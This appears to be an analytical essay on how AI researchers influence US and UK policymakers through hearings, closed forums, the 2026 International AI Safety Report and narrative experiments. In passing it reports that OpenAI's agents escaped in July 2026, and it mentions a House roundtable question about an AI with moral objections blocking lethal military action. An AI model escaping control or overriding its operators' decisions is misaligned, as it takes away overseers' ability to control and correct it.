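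The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, took the danger seriously. He thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away," according to Leach. But he compared AI development to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Officials can fail to act on a warning because they think action is impossible, and persuading more researchers to speak would not necessarily change that.

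Leach blames this fatalism on the industry, whose representatives often described AI as unstoppable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, said the genie was out of the bottle. Leach points out that Senator Cory Booker used the same image, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from him.

There is better evidence that senators dropped the industry's qualifications. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not do this. At the second, Blumenthal included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses." Policymakers can therefore drop a scientist's caveats even if the scientist avoids reporters and testifies carefully.

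Classifying witnesses by employer also reveals little about their opinions. Russell, an academic who has warned about AI for years, told senators that building AI with human-level abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Someone could quote his testimony selectively to support either hype or doom.

Politics affects who gets invited to testify. In May 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership. According to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, witnesses from the US Chamber of Commerce and R Street, a free-market think tank, planned to warn that European-style rules could stifle innovation. A witness for the Democrats planned to defend state laws as the only protection against abuses by large technology companies. Both sides apparently chose witnesses who supported their positions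 on regulation, which would leave out many experts whether or not they feared the press.

Committees may also return to witnesses they already know, as reporters return to quotable professors. One R Street Institute witness testified at three House hearings on AI in three months, covering competition with China, state regulation and the government's own use of AI.

### Behind closed doors

Closed meetings can include researchers who would never risk an interview. According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary hearings were not enough to deal with AI. He and three colleagues organized nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. VentureBeat reported that the first was closed to journalists and the public.

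The Senate AI Working Group reported more than 150 experts at its nine sessions, while Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. The organizers wanted each session to include AI companies of different sizes, hardware suppliers, academics and civil society groups such as labor unions.

The eighth forum, on AI's risks, brought together people with very different interests. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Schumer's office, lists Bengio, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. It also lists Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Janet Haven of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies technology's effects on society. MIRI was represented even though it couldn't keep up with journalists' requests that year. The forum on innovation included Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Casado's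 firm, and someone from a labor federation's technology institute, according to Senator Schumer's office.

These lists show that senators invited people worried about extinction, but not whether the senators heard a typical mix of opinions. An Anthropic co-founder and an investor in AI companies both count as industry, even if they disagree completely about the danger. The working group published links to participants' written statements, so a researcher could classify each person's view of catastrophic risk and compare the results with surveys of the field.

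The House has also held private discussions. An article posted by Rep. Min's office describes a 2026 roundtable at which members of an oversight subcommittee met AI executives, academics and people who use AI at major companies. Members asked about fake pornographic images, AI in the war with Iran, energy use, and whether an AI system with moral objections could stop American forces from taking lethal action.

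Private meetings do not give every researcher who avoids publicity a way to reach policymakers. An unknown doctoral student may prefer a private meeting to an interview but is unlikely to be invited to either.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* gives researchers a way to influence governments through their published work. World leaders called for it at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, and the British government appointed Bengio to lead it. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026.

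The UK government's rules for the first edition let the chair choose the authors and decide the scope and final wording. AI researchers do not elect the authors. For the 2026 edition, Bengio kept ultimate responsibility, and the writing team as a whole had full discretion over the content.

The writing team looks very different from the Senate's witnesses. Of the 33 named writers and chapter leads, 14 list a university affiliation. Most of the others list research institutes, think tanks or organizations concerned with AI's effects. None lists a company that builds leading AI models.

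Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed the 2026 edition, as did about 30 civil society organizations and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The countries the report names as having nominees on the panel include China but not the United States. The senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey.

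According to the UK government's 2024 notice on procedures for the *International AI Safety Report*, the writers should explain where and why experts disagree. If they cannot reach a consensus, they can note dissenting views. But they only have to incorporate reviewers' comments "where appropriate," so they can still leave out an objection.

The executive summary of the 2026 edition describes disagreements by subject. Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost to AI, while others expect much lower employment and wages. On loss of control, they write that current systems lack the abilities to pose such a risk but are improving in relevant areas. They do not say how many experts hold each view, so an official who reads the summary cannot tell from it whether economists are evenly divided or a few dissent from the majority.

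People who think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms could object to the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new edition drops these topics to focus on what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks," which arise from the most capable systems. They explain that uncertainty is highest about these risks and that other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, cover broader concerns. The new edition still discusses some harms that have already happened, such as scams and fake intimate images.

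A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. This one covers evidence published before December 2025, so officials could not have used it to understand the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They had to rely on the company, their own advisers or the news for that.

### What stories do to their audience

Legislators respond to vivid stories even when no newspaper is involved. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails contained a narrative, others expert information, and others only background about the think tank. One narrative was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China.

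The researchers recorded whether each office clicked on a story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. They write in The Living Library that a narrative raised engagement by 30 percent compared with background alone, and that expert information raised it by about as much.

The 30 percent increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices would have responded to the background email, about 13 would have responded to a story. A click shows interest rather than agreement, and it may have come from an assistant. Neither story was about extinction, so the experiment does not show how legislators would react to one that was. But researchers who avoid journalists because they turn arguments into stories may find that legislators also respond more to stories.

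*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. According to the Swiss research network DIZH, the experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw different accounts of AI's risks, and concern about current problems stayed high even among those who saw dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of discussing present ones.

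The LessWrong article *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a post in which Hoes gave the sample size as 10,800 and wrote that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom." The article objects to that phrase but welcomes the finding. The phrase suggests that Hoes did not want to defend people who warn of extinction, which makes the result a little more convincing.

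The experiments are good evidence that a dramatic warning does not make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short term. But a committee has limited time for hearings and has to choose which subjects to cover, even if its members worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public and did not measure how governments divide their time, staff or money. The Lords committee could therefore have been right in 2024 that British policy was too focused on existential risk, even though the public was not distracted.

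### Money, access and the press

The technology industry's large share of Senate witnesses has simpler explanations than professors' fear of reporters. Companies can pay people to follow legislation, draft testimony and get to know legislators' staff. Senators who want to regulate a product also have good reason to question the people who make it. A count of witnesses does not include lobbying or corporate funding of academic research, which Leach mentions as further sources of industry influence. American lobbying disclosures show who paid and which issues they raised, but not what their experts told officials. Employers can narrow the range of views further by restricting what their staff say.

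These explanations make different predictions. If money and access matter most, academics who willingly give interviews should be almost as rare at hearings as those who avoid reporters. If fear of the press matters most, the academics missing from hearings should mainly be those who avoid reporters, and they should accept private invitations more often than public ones. Witness lists can't show which explanation is right because they include only the people who testified. Committee staff would need to record whom they invited, who declined and why.

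Even those records would miss researchers whom nobody invited because they weren't in the news. A scientist who stopped giving interviews after a bad article might never be invited, and so never refuse to testify. Staff would also have to note where they found each name. If most came from news articles, researchers who avoided reporters would lose much of their influence on legislators, but if most came from lobbyists or earlier witness lists, avoiding reporters would make little difference.
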